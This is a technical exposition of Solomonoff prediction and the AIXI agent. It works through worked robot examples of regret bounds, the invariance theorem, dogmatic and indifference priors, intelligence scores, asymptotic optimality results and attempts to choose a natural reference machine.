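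Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes", which assign probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent's own actions become evidence. If a robot reaches for a ball, universes in which it was likely to reach gain weight, and its predictions about other robots of the same design may change too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links agent and environment in this way, whatever the reference machine. A program that uses the same code for two similar robots is shorter than one that describes them separately, so it gets more prior weight.

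To choose an action, the ideal agent of Meulemans and colleagues keeps the mixture's predictions of percepts but replaces its predictions of the agent's actions with the best policy it can find. This makes the magnet problem worse. Suppose the controller is certain to press the dead button in every universe where the magnet damages it, and is intact in all others. When the agent evaluates the plan "reach, then pick up the ball", it rules out the universes with damage because the second action contradicts them. Only universes with an intact controller remain, so the plan is worth 1.5 however probable the damage was. Meulemans and colleagues state that their requirements for embedded agents don't cover cases where the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy.

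Self-AIXI can handle the magnet because it predicts its later actions with a mixture of policies. If that mixture gives probability p to a scrambled controller that presses the dead button, and otherwise expects the robot to pick up the ball, reaching is worth 1.5 − p, as it was with "takeover", although here the hypothesis is that the agent itself will choose badly. However, its planning is weaker. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for some reference machines and environments, agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead never converge to the best response to their own beliefs.

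None of these agents passes the universal-mixture test for being AIXI. Reflective AIXI maximises reward over a different class of environments, which makes it an AIξ. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues uses universes as its hypotheses, and Self-AIXI doesn't always take the action with the highest expected reward under full planning. A designer who wants to keep AIXI has to describe damage to the controller as an environment that stops responding to the agent's actions.

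## What prior knowledge changes in prediction

A robot that only watches the table is a pure predictor. It takes no actions and gives a probability for each next bit from its camera. There are exact limits on how much a physics prior can help or harm its predictions.

### Loss on any sequence

As before, a predictor that gives probability p to the bit that occurs has a loss of −log₂ p bits. Over a sequence x, the probabilities of the successive bits multiply to ν(x), so the losses add up to −log₂ ν(x). The earlier limit on how far a mixture ξ can fall behind any hypothesis ν that it contains then follows from dominance:

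−log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) = log₂ (ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂ (ν(x)/(w(ν)ν(x))) = −log₂ w(ν).

The left side is the regret of ξ relative to ν. The derivation does not depend on where x comes from, so it holds even if an adversary picks x.

For example, suppose a designer halves every weight in the four-program machine and then adds 1/2 to the weight of the program in which the ball keeps passing behind a screen. That program's weight rises from 1/8 to 9/16.

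| Actual frames | Total loss, original prior | Total loss, new prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1111… (ball stays in view) | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 11001100… (ball passes behind a screen) | 3 bits | 0.8 bits |

Here the total loss equals −log₂ of the true program's weight, because all the other programs drop out and the true one never errs.

The robot's simulator ρ has a 2,000-bit program, so under the usual weights the mixture can lose up to 2,000 bits more than ρ. Reweighting with q = q' = 1/2 lowers this bound to 1 bit. It also raises the bound for a rival hypothesis with a 500-bit program from 500 bits to 501.

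The new prior ξ' = ½ξ + ½ρ gives every sequence at least half the probability that ξ gives it, so its total loss is at most 1 bit more than that of ξ, even if every hypothesis predicts badly. The added copy of ρ has most of the weight only while ρ(x) > ξ(x), meaning that ρ has predicted better than ξ so far.

After ρ has predicted well for a long time, the robot can keep relying on it for a while when it starts predicting badly. Suppose ρ has gained a lead of 300 bits over ξ on rolling balls, and then somebody replaces the balls with soap bubbles. If ρ loses 6.6 bits to ξ on every burst bubble, it keeps most of the weight for 45 bubbles. During that time the robot predicts much worse than it would have without the physics prior, although its total loss, including on the rolling balls, is still at most 1 bit higher.

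The bound also helps with choosing q'. Raising it from 1/2 to 0.999 reduces the loss by less than 1 bit if the simulator is right, but can increase it by about nine bits if the simulator is wrong. Excluding all alternatives to the simulator gives them zero weight, and because −log₂ 0 is infinite, the bound then places no limit on the loss.

### Expected error

Solomonoff proved a bound on the errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose a computable source μ with weight w generates the data. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next bit is a 1. The expected sum of these errors over all steps is at most −½ ln w. With the usual weights, this bound is K(μ) · ln 2 / 2, the form given in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*.

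This result follows from the regret bound. In natural logarithms, the expected regret relative to μ is at most −ln w. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the predictor assigns it probability r, that step adds at least 2(p − r)² to the expected regret. The expected sum of (p − r)² over all steps is therefore at most −(ln w)/2.

Here are the bounds for the robot, with the program lengths from the earlier comparison of reweighting and the machine V:

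| What generates the data | Original prior | Reweighted, q = q' = 1/2 | Machine V with physics library |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator ρ (2,000 bits) | 693.1 | 0.35 | 489.0 |
| The same table with a cat (3,000 bits) | 1,039.7 | 1,040.1 | 835.6 |
| A 500-bit program without solid objects | 173.3 | 173.6 | 173.6 |

If the simulator is correct, reweighting lowers the bound from about 693 to about 0.35. If the 500-bit program is correct instead, reweighting raises the bound only slightly, from about 173.3 to 173.6.

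Each prediction that misses the true probability by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so a bound on the total also limits the expected number of such misses. If ρ is right, that limit is about 69,300 with the original prior and 35 with the reweighted prior. For the 500-bit program, reweighting raises the limit from 17,329 to 17,363.

A robot that has to guess each bit outright makes mistakes even when it knows the true probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a bound for this case. If the true source's own guesses would be wrong E times on average, the universal predictor's expected number of additional wrong guesses is at most

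K ln 4 + √(2 E K ln 16),

where K is the complexity of the source. Suppose noise causes 10,000 wrong guesses that nobody could avoid. The limit on additional ones is then about 13,300 for K = 2,000 and 237 for K = 1. Going from 500 bits to 501 raises it from 5,959 to 5,965.

These are all upper limits, and the original prior may do much better. It contains the 1,400-bit disc model, which predicts the same images as ρ until somebody moves the camera. Until then, the original prior can lose at most 1,400 bits more than ρ, and a shorter, rougher model may lower this limit.

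A record of past data lowers the bound on future errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a bound that, after n observations x, depends on K(μ|x) + K(n) instead of K(μ). Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a source that repeats one image of about a million bits. The initial bound allows about a million errors, but after one copy of the image, the bound on future errors is tiny. An hour of film can likewise lower the bound on errors the robot makes because it doesn't know the grain of the table or the optics of the lens. The film helps less if the future differs from it, because K(μ|x) then stays large.

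### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem compares two reference machines, U and V. If a program of c bits makes U imitate V, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The same holds in the other direction, usually with a different constant. Correspondingly, the prior M_U gives every sequence at least 2^(−c) times the probability that M_V gives it, so M_U's total loss is at most c bits higher than M_V's.

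V, the machine with the physics library, can run any program written for the old machine after one extra bit, so the new prior loses at most 1 bit more than the old one. To simulate V, the old machine needs a copy of the library and a little extra code, about 600 bits in all. The library can therefore reduce the robot's lifetime loss by at most about 600 bits, whatever it sees.

A limit of 600 bits on the loss still allows many mistakes about the bits that matter. A predictor that gives a probability of 0.1 to the ball coming out from behind the screen loses 3.3 bits when it does come out, so the limit allows about 180 such mistakes. Yet 600 bits seems very little for a robot with a camera, since a single black-and-white image of 25 by 25 pixels has 625 bits.

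The theorem puts no limit on c. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They call this a "philosophical nuisance", because such a machine would need the string built in. They propose to count a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on a machine that everybody accepts. They admit that this definition is circular, since there is no agreed machine. The definition also sets no maximum length for the interpreter, so we can't use it to decide whether a machine with a 600-bit physics library is natural.

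For any short string x and any finite continuation y, some machine gives y a high probability after x. Suppose the robot has seen the ball in five frames. A designer can give a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that these five frames come first and then a million frames without a ball. The result is still a universal mixture, and after the five frames it predicts the million empty ones with a probability of at least 99.9%. If the ball is still there in the sixth frame, the hypothesis's weight falls to zero. Although the prediction was absurd, the total loss is only about ten bits higher than without the added hypothesis.

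Solomonoff's emphasis changed over time. In *Main Points of Algorithmic Probability* (1985), he called the predictions "relatively insensitive" to the choice of machine, and even less sensitive with a lot of data. In 2009 he warned that with small samples, which are common in AI, the choice of machine can change the results considerably. The two statements are compatible, but the 2009 warning applies to a designer who adds physics so that the robot predicts well from the first day, when it has little data.

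### Predictors that never agree

Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal predictors, including the robot's original prior and its physics prior, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This complicates a defence of the prior described in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, that universal predictors can be expected to agree given enough data.

The two mixtures can disagree forever on some sequences and still converge with probability 1. Suppose a computable source μ generates the data. Both mixtures give μ a positive weight, so with μ-probability 1 their predictions converge to the true probabilities, and hence to each other. This holds for any computable μ, so no computable source has a positive chance of producing a sequence on which the mixtures disagree forever.

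A fair coin has similar exceptions. The share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, although an all-heads sequence is possible. For the two predictors, the exceptions are all uncomputable, because if a program prints a sequence, some source produces it with certainty, and both predictors learn it.

Solomonoff's error bound is enough to prove convergence for the next bit, although *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it too weak and uses a separate theorem. If the expected sum of the squared errors is finite, then the sum itself is finite with probability 1. In that case, only finitely many errors can exceed any given positive size, so the errors shrink to zero.

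Saarinen (2025) cites a result by Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to converge even on some Martin-Löf random sequences. These sequences don't look unusual, since they pass every statistical test of a very broad computable kind. Hutter and Muchnik also constructed predictors that converge on all Martin-Löf random sequences, but these predictors are not universal.

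So if the camera's data come from a computable source, the choice between the physics prior and the original universal prior eventually stops mattering for prediction. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. If the source is not computable, their predictions may differ forever, but the physics prior's total loss still exceeds the original's by at most 1 bit.

### Information vantage points

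If the machine matters for small samples, a principle for choosing it would be useful. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland propose starting from what the predictor's designer already knows.

They first argue that data alone can't justify any prediction. Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, and we know that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0, so the data don't favor mapping 0 to 0, even though most people would guess that. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because they are likewise consistent with every possible next function.

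To avoid this problem, they compare a predictor only with others that somebody could build. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. For *Hamlet*, that pointer could be the full text, a compressed file, a download command, or just the title for a reader who knows the play by heart. An information vantage point is everything an observer can point to in this way. Formally, it is a universal machine U with an extra tape q that holds this information. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that U prints output beginning with x when its program is a sequence of coin flips and it can read q.

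Suppose a rival predictor has the code p. The regret of M^q relative to this rival is, up to a constant that depends only on U, at most

log₂ (M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)),

where M^(p,q) can read p as well as q. This is the number of bits that M^q would save on the data x if it could also read the rival's code.

The bound can be much tighter than one based on program length. Adding 1,000 random bits to the simulator's code raises its program length from 2,000 bits to about 3,000, but hardly changes the tighter bound unless those bits happen to contain information about the camera images. Likewise, a physics library gives a rival no advantage if q already contains the same library.

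Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't be expected to create much information about the data, even if it uses random numbers. A simulator helps the robot because its designer has seen balls roll, or has learned from people who have. If the designer is a computable process, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, she can pass on what she knows about unseen data but can't invent more. They conclude that no realistic predictor substantially outperforms M^q.

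This makes the choice of prior partly a question of fact, namely whether the designer has a physics library. The information in the library may still be wrong. A mistaken textbook on the tape also gets a short pointer, and the robot has to discover the textbook's errors from the data.

Predictions also depend on whether knowledge goes on the tape or into the history. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the two options nearly equivalent, but Ebtekar and colleagues give a case where they differ. Suppose a film shows a ball coming out from behind a screen n times in a row. If the film is at the start of the history, the probability that the ball fails to appear next time goes to zero as n grows. If the film is on the tape, this probability stays above some fixed positive number, however long the film is, because the hypothesis "no ball comes out" has a short program and only has to fit what happens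 after the film. A designer who wants the film to count as evidence should put it in the history.

Vantage points can also help explain why a predictor fails. Some image classifiers identify water birds by the water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake from the same pictures, a better algorithm won't fix it, and the engineers have to supply more information. They can only estimate what M^q would do, because nobody can compute it.

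The regret bound for M^q covers only log loss, under which a predictor can hedge by giving both outcomes some probability. If the predictor has to name the next bit, Putnam's recipe produces a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time. One of the rules "always say 0" and "always say 1" is right at least half the time on the same sequence, so the number of additional mistakes M^q makes compared with that rule grows without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would occur naturally, and if the true source's expected number of mistakes is finite, the 2016 bound on wrong guesses keeps the expected number of additional mistakes finite too. An agent also has to commit to an action, and its actions determine which data it sees, so a small prediction error does not guarantee a high reward.

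## How a prior can lock AIXI into bad behaviour

A robot stands in front of a dark doorway. Its physics prior assigns probability 0.99 to a fatal drop behind the doorway, after which the reward is 0 forever, and 0.01 to an ordinary room where the reward is 1 at every step. The reward for staying outside is 0.3 at every step. The expected reward per step for entering is only 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.01, so the robot stays outside.

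As with the cliff that AIXI never jumps off, the robot sees nothing that distinguishes the two hypotheses, so their probabilities remain 0.99 and 0.01. It faces the same choice at every step and always stays. If there is a room, the robot loses 0.7 per step forever.

A longer lifetime doesn't help when the drop is fatal, because the agent would lose all its future reward, however long that future is. It would have helped the agent that stopped reaching behind the screen when the program for "persist" became one bit longer. With three steps instead of two, that agent would reach again, because a failed attempt loses the reward of only one step.

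A pure predictor with the same beliefs corrects them after one observation. Suppose it watches a person walk through the doorway and stand in a room. It gave this a probability of 0.01, so its log loss is 6.6 bits, and the observation rules out a drop. The predictor gets this evidence whatever it believes, whereas the robot's beliefs determine its actions, and therefore which evidence it gets.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

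AIXI does learn to predict the consequences of what it actually does. Suppose an agent follows a policy π in an environment μ that has a positive weight in the mixture ξ. Then, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h grows. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from dominance. Because ξ dominates μ, its forecast of the entire future under π converges to the true one, and two environments that agree about the future under π also agree about the value of π.

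This result, on-policy convergence, covers only the policy the agent follows. The robot correctly estimates the value of staying outside as 0.3. It estimates the value of entering as 0.01 when the true value is 1, and the theorem doesn't imply that this estimate will ever improve.

### The dogmatic prior

The invariance theorem limits how much worse predictions can get when the reference machine changes. Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem holds for AIXI's actions. Their main example is a prior that can be built to make AIXI follow almost any policy the designer chooses.

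Let π be any computable policy, such as "always press the button". The construction has two steps:

1. Define an environment ν that produces the same percepts as the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. From the first other action onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever.
2. Mix the two: ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number. By the mixing lemma, ξ' is a universal mixture.

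ν and ξ give every history the same probability while the agent follows π. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their shares stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) however long the agent follows π. With ε = 0.01, that is about 99% for ν and 1% for ξ.

Now suppose that pressing the button for ever is worth 0.4 under ξ. The agent compares:

| Next action | Value under ν (share 0.990) | Value under ξ (share 0.0099) | Value under ξ' |
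|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anything else | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 |

Pressing is the only optimal action. The same calculation applies after any history in which the agent has followed π and the value of π under ξ is above ε. Leike and Hutter call ξ' a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy to avoid expected punishment.

The agent gives up π only if it expects almost no reward from following π. An operator could try to cause this by withholding rewards, but would have to lower the expected value of pressing the button to about 0.01. With a much smaller ε, a few accidental rewards might be enough to keep the agent pressing the button.

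As a predictor, ξ' is nearly as good as ξ. It gives every sequence of percepts at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives it, so with ε = 0.01 its total loss is at most 7.6 bits higher. But an agent that uses ξ' instead of ξ can lose most of its reward at every step.

Leike and Hutter apply this to simple tasks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin flip would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem, where the agent chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, the prior can keep AIXI playing any machine whose average payout is above zero.

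The problem also affects Bayesian agents other than AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof in which every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but penalizes any deviation. Shifting prior weight from the environments to their twins locks any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include such twins into following π, even if the mixture itself isn't one of its hypotheses.

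### Every policy is an AIXI

The dogmatic prior lets AIXI imitate any computable policy π as closely as one wants. Suppose the discount weights are γₜ = 1/2ᵗ and the designer wants AIXI's value to be within 0.01 of π's. Only 1/128 of the total discount weight is left after seven steps, so AIXI only has to match π until then. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive value under ξ after each of them. If the designer picks an ε below the smallest of these values, AIXI acts like π for all seven steps, and the two values differ by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

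An agent with a finite lifetime can imitate a policy perfectly, even if the policy as a whole isn't computable, because all the histories that matter fit into a finite table. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every policy there is a universal mixture under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones until the end of the agent's life. They title this result "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI".

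A designer who proves that a robot is AIXI therefore hasn't shown anything about how it will behave. If the robot's prior gives some expected reward to pressing a button that does nothing, the robot could press that button for its entire lifetime and still be AIXI.

### The indifference prior

A different construction makes all policies equally good under a single prior. The agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. The new reference machine reads m bits before the program and uses them as a mask. Where the mask has a 1, the machine switches the agent's action to the other one. It then runs the old machine on the altered actions.

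When coin flips supply the input, the mask is random. Whether the robot tries to reach or to press the button, it will do each with probability 1/2. Each step has its own coin flip, so knowing that the first action was swapped doesn't help the robot predict whether the second will be. All policies therefore have the same value, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The new machine is universal, because a mask of m zeros leaves every action unchanged. But for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the mask adds 1,000 bits to every program. The construction also depends on m, so if the designer extends the lifetime to 1,001 steps without changing the machine, the last action has no mask and the agent may again prefer one action to another.

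### The Gödel prior

The Gödel prior, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, disables AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, but does not affect AIXI itself. Hutter designed AIXItl to do at least as well as any program that meets certain limits on length and running time and has a short enough proof that it never overstates the value of its own policy. AIXItl searches for these proofs. At each step, it runs all the programs it has found proofs for and takes the action of the one with the highest claimed value.

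Suppose the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Leike modifies the reference machine so that at step k it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in these axioms. If it finds one, it outputs 2, an impossible value because no value exceeds 1. Otherwise it behaves like the original machine.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the two machines behave identically and give the same prior. But Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that some program never overstates its value would imply that the search never succeeds, and hence that the axioms are consistent. So no program has such a proof. However much time AIXItl has, its list of approved programs stays empty, so it has no action to take.

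The failure comes from how the designer described the machine, even though this prior contains no false belief about the world. The choice of description makes no difference to an ideal agent, but it does to one that has to prove things about its own prior.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

One way to defend AIXI is to say that it is the most intelligent agent possible. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves goals across many environments. The score of a policy π is

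Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν,

with values taken from the start of the agent's life. This sum equals the value of π under the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest score by definition if one uses the same ξ for the agent and for the test.

With a different prior for the test, the ranking can change. Here are the scores of two policies if the doorway is the only thing the test covers:

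| Policy | A drop has probability 0.99 | A drop has probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Enter | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Leike and Hutter prove that the differences can be almost as large as the scale allows. They make AIXI score badly on a given test by picking a computable policy whose score is close to the lowest possible and giving AIXI the dogmatic prior for it. They can also make a given AIXI score badly by changing the test. They look up its first action and add an environment where that action leads to reward 0 forever and any other action leads to reward 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores below 0.001 and an agent that starts differently scores above 0.999. They also prove that doing nothing is very nearly the most intelligent policy on at least one test.

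*From AGI to ASI* still uses the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI as its upper bound, and suggests that agents can in principle continuously improve their scores as they get more computing power and data. This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's results as long as the reference machine stays fixed. But two laboratories using different reference machines could rank the same agents in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

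A second defence of AIXI used Pareto optimality, which does not depend on any weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is too.

If a rival policy does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes π's action and 0 for ever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it isn't at least as good as π in every environment. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, even that of a robot that always presses a button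 that does nothing, so the proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal is no evidence that it acts well.

### Orseau's proof

In 2000, Hutter claimed that AIXI could asymptotically learn every problem "of relevance" if its horizon grows without limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of asymptotic optimality. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of a class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

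Hutter conjectured that AIXI has the weak property for all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010), and the refutation holds for every prior that gives all computable environments a positive weight. He published a further paper on the problem, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, in 2013.

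The proof can be illustrated with an environment μ that contains a button and an empty corridor. The button gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. An agent that enters the corridor at step t gets no reward until at most 1/t of its remaining discount weight is left, so on each visit it loses almost all the discounted reward it could still have received.

Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. Whenever it enters at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which goes to zero. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of that value must also go to zero. But μ is deterministic and has never made a wrong prediction, so its probability never falls below its initial weight w(μ). Pressing the button for ever is worth 0.5 in μ, so AIXI can always expect at least w(μ)/2 from doing that. If w(μ) is 1/1000, that is 0.0005. AIXI would not enter the corridor when it expects less than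 this from entering, so after some step t₀ it never enters again.

A second environment is identical to μ up to t₀, but from then on its corridor gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history there, so it keeps pressing the button. It gets 0.5 per step instead of 1, and because this gap never shrinks, the average gap doesn't either. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", meaning that at some point the agent settles for what it has.

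Other agents have a similar difficulty with strong asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy achieves it in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves. In another environment, a downward run that uses up a quarter of the agent's remaining discount weight unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. That run is worth about 3/4, but the agent never makes it and stays at 1/2. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent with a bounded horizon can avoid this problem by choosing some of its actions at random.

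It is less clear that AIXI should have either property. A robot that walks into a fatal drop gets a reward of 0 from then on whatever it does, so every action is equally good and the robot counts as optimal. To satisfy the definition whether or not there is a drop behind the doorway, a robot would have to go through it at some point. AIXI fails to satisfy the definition partly because it does not take that risk.

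### Where the agent still succeeds

Leike and Hutter mention two cases in which a bad prior does no permanent harm. In the first, the agent's task is to predict a sequence, and it cares only about the next reward. Suppose the prior makes it expect punishment for deviating from a policy that gets only every third bit right. Once the agent has learned the sequence, it knows when the policy is about to guess wrong. At those steps, it expects almost no reward from following the policy, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it from giving the right answer. With a longer horizon, the rewards from the policy's later correct guesses would have kept it obedient.

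A short horizon would not help the robot at the doorway, because over a single step entering is still worth 0.01 and staying 0.3. Sequence prediction is easier because a predictor learns the right answer even after a wrong guess, while the robot learns nothing about the room by staying outside.

The second case is the ergodic Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if, roughly, the agent can always return to any state, so it can recover from any mistake. The Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal here if there are finitely many states and its effective horizon (the number of steps that carry nearly all of its remaining discount weight) grows without limit.

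To see why the horizon matters, replace the fatal drop with a pit from which the robot needs ten steps to climb out. Suppose it has L steps left, without discounting:

- Stay: 0.3 · L
- Enter: 0.99 · 0.3 · (L − 10) + 0.01 · L = 0.307 · L − 2.97

Entering is better once L is at least 425. The probability of a pit is still 0.99, but with enough time left, a 1% chance of a much better room outweighs ten lost steps. With a bounded horizon, the future may never be long enough to justify the attempt, so a dogmatic prior can lock the agent into bad behaviour even though it could recover from every mistake.

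*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* restricts this result to agents whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes. Such a mixture isn't universal, so the agent is an AIξ and not AIXI. The mixture also has no hypothesis in which a fall is fatal, which is a dangerous omission if the robot works near real drops.

### Whether bad priors are contrived

A natural objection to these results is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter say the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors should count as unnatural. The indifference prior needs a mask as long as the agent's life, and the dogmatic prior gives about 99% of the weight to an environment designed to protect one policy.

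The doorway needs nothing of this kind. Suppose the designer tuned the simulator on holes, which look black to the camera, and the room has a black carpet. The robot then has an ordinary mistaken belief, and it doesn't have to be nearly certain of it. The agent stays outside whenever the probability of a drop exceeds 1 minus the reward for staying:

| Reward for staying | The agent never enters if a drop is more probable than |
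|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent that is already doing well will therefore give up a better option because of a mild suspicion. One can defend this too, since a person who thought a doorway had even a 10% chance of being fatal would be right to keep out. The robot's decision is reasonable given its prior, but the robot has no way to discover that the prior is wrong.

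That depends on whether the robot has a safer test than walking in. If it can throw a ball through the doorway and hear whether it lands, it gives up one step's reward of 0.3 to do so. In 1% of cases, it then earns 0.7 more at every remaining step, so throwing the ball raises its expected total reward if it has at least 44 steps left. AIXI would do this without being told to. Under a dogmatic prior, throwing the ball would be a forbidden action too. So the reply is right that locking an agent out of every alternative takes a strange prior, but an ordinary error can lock it out of a single option that it has no safe way to test.

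A designer can also create a dogmatic prior by accident. Suppose the simulator ρ covers only the table and stops producing percepts when the arm moves past the edge. The designer may have intended only to leave the rest of the room unmodelled. But AIXI treats missing percepts like a reward of 0 forever, so under ρ every policy that leaves the table gets no further reward. If reweighting has given ρ half of the total weight, the environments that predict the table equally well and continue beyond its edge have only a tiny share, and nothing that happens on the table can raise their weight relative to ρ's. As long as the table offers some reward, the robot will never reach for a ball that has rolled off the table.

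## How to limit the harm of a mistaken prior

The robot's caution keeps it out of the safe room, so it never discovers that its belief about the room is mistaken. A designer can try to prevent such mistakes by restricting the choice of reference machine, or reduce their influence by averaging over many machines. If the prior still contains a mistake, the agent can explore to test it, or an operator can correct it.

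### The search for a natural machine

If s is a string of one million coin flips, an ordinary universal machine has no program for s much shorter than s itself, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a second machine that prints s on the input 0 and, if the input starts with 1, runs the ordinary machine on the rest. This second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

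The second machine looks rigged, and Müller tried to turn that impression into a definition, on the idea that unnatural machines may be the ones that are hard to imitate. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the million bits of s to imitate the rigged one.

To measure this, Müller uses a random walk from machine to machine. Fixing the first input bit of a universal machine leaves a machine that reads the rest of the input. At least one of the two possible bits gives another universal machine, and if both do, the walk chooses between them by a coin flip. The walk should reach easily imitated machines often and rigged ones rarely. If the long-run share of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a fixed positive number, these shares (a stationary distribution) could serve as natural weights for the machines.

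Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. The proof uses a chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into a fixed universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The walk therefore leaves the chain with probability 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃. The probability that it never leaves is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · … ≈ 0.29.

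A chain with a positive chance of never returning to its starting point cannot converge to a stationary distribution. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In one example, a particular string of input bits resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine, but somebody has to choose that string and that machine.

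Müller expects every other attempt to fail too, because one can always rename the outputs. If a camera starts to write black pixels as 1 instead of 0, the images are the same, but a string that used to have a short program may now need a longer one. Applying the same renaming to every machine in a set gives another set that is just as good by Müller's criterion. For the robot, this means no one can find a natural machine without first settling on a natural image format.

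### Short translations in both directions

A more modest safeguard is to pick a standard machine and accept another one only if each can imitate the other with a short translation program. Leike and Hutter discuss this demand and list upper bounds on the translation lengths for their bad priors. The machine V with the physics library is added here for comparison:

| Machine | Bits it needs to imitate the standard machine | Bits the standard machine needs to imitate it |
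|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | The length of a program for the number 1,000, plus a constant |
| Dogmatic prior, ε = 1/1024 | 10 | The lengths of programs for the favoured policy and for ε, plus a constant |
| V with the physics library | 1 | About 600 |

A limit of 700 bits would rule out the indifference prior and allow V. But it would also allow the dogmatic prior for any policy with a short enough program, such as "always press the button."

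Ordinary mistakes take even fewer bits. Raising the odds of a drop behind the doorway from 1:1 to 99:1 takes less than seven. A limit on translation length strict enough to prevent this would also prevent the designer from expressing equal confidence that balls persist, because translation length measures how far a prior departs from the standard one, whether or not the departure is correct.

The requirement is also as circular as Rathmanner and Hutter's definition of a natural machine. Every machine that meets the requirement is universal, so the agent remains AIXI, but the designer gets little protection against a mistaken prior.

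### Averaging over machines

A designer who can't justify one machine can spread belief over many. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, defines such an average as

P(x) = Σ H(U) M_U(x), summed over universal machines U,

where M_U is the Solomonoff prior of the machine U and H(U) is its weight. H is called a hyperprior, because it is a prior over priors.

Young proves that these averages are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. One direction is easy. Each M_U is already a weighted sum of hypotheses, so one can multiply out the average and collect the weight of each hypothesis, which stays positive. For the other direction, take any universal mixture ξ and any average c of the kind above. A small enough share δ of c can be subtracted from ξ to leave a universal mixture ξ', once one has rescaled the rest:

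ξ = (1 − δ)ξ' + δc.
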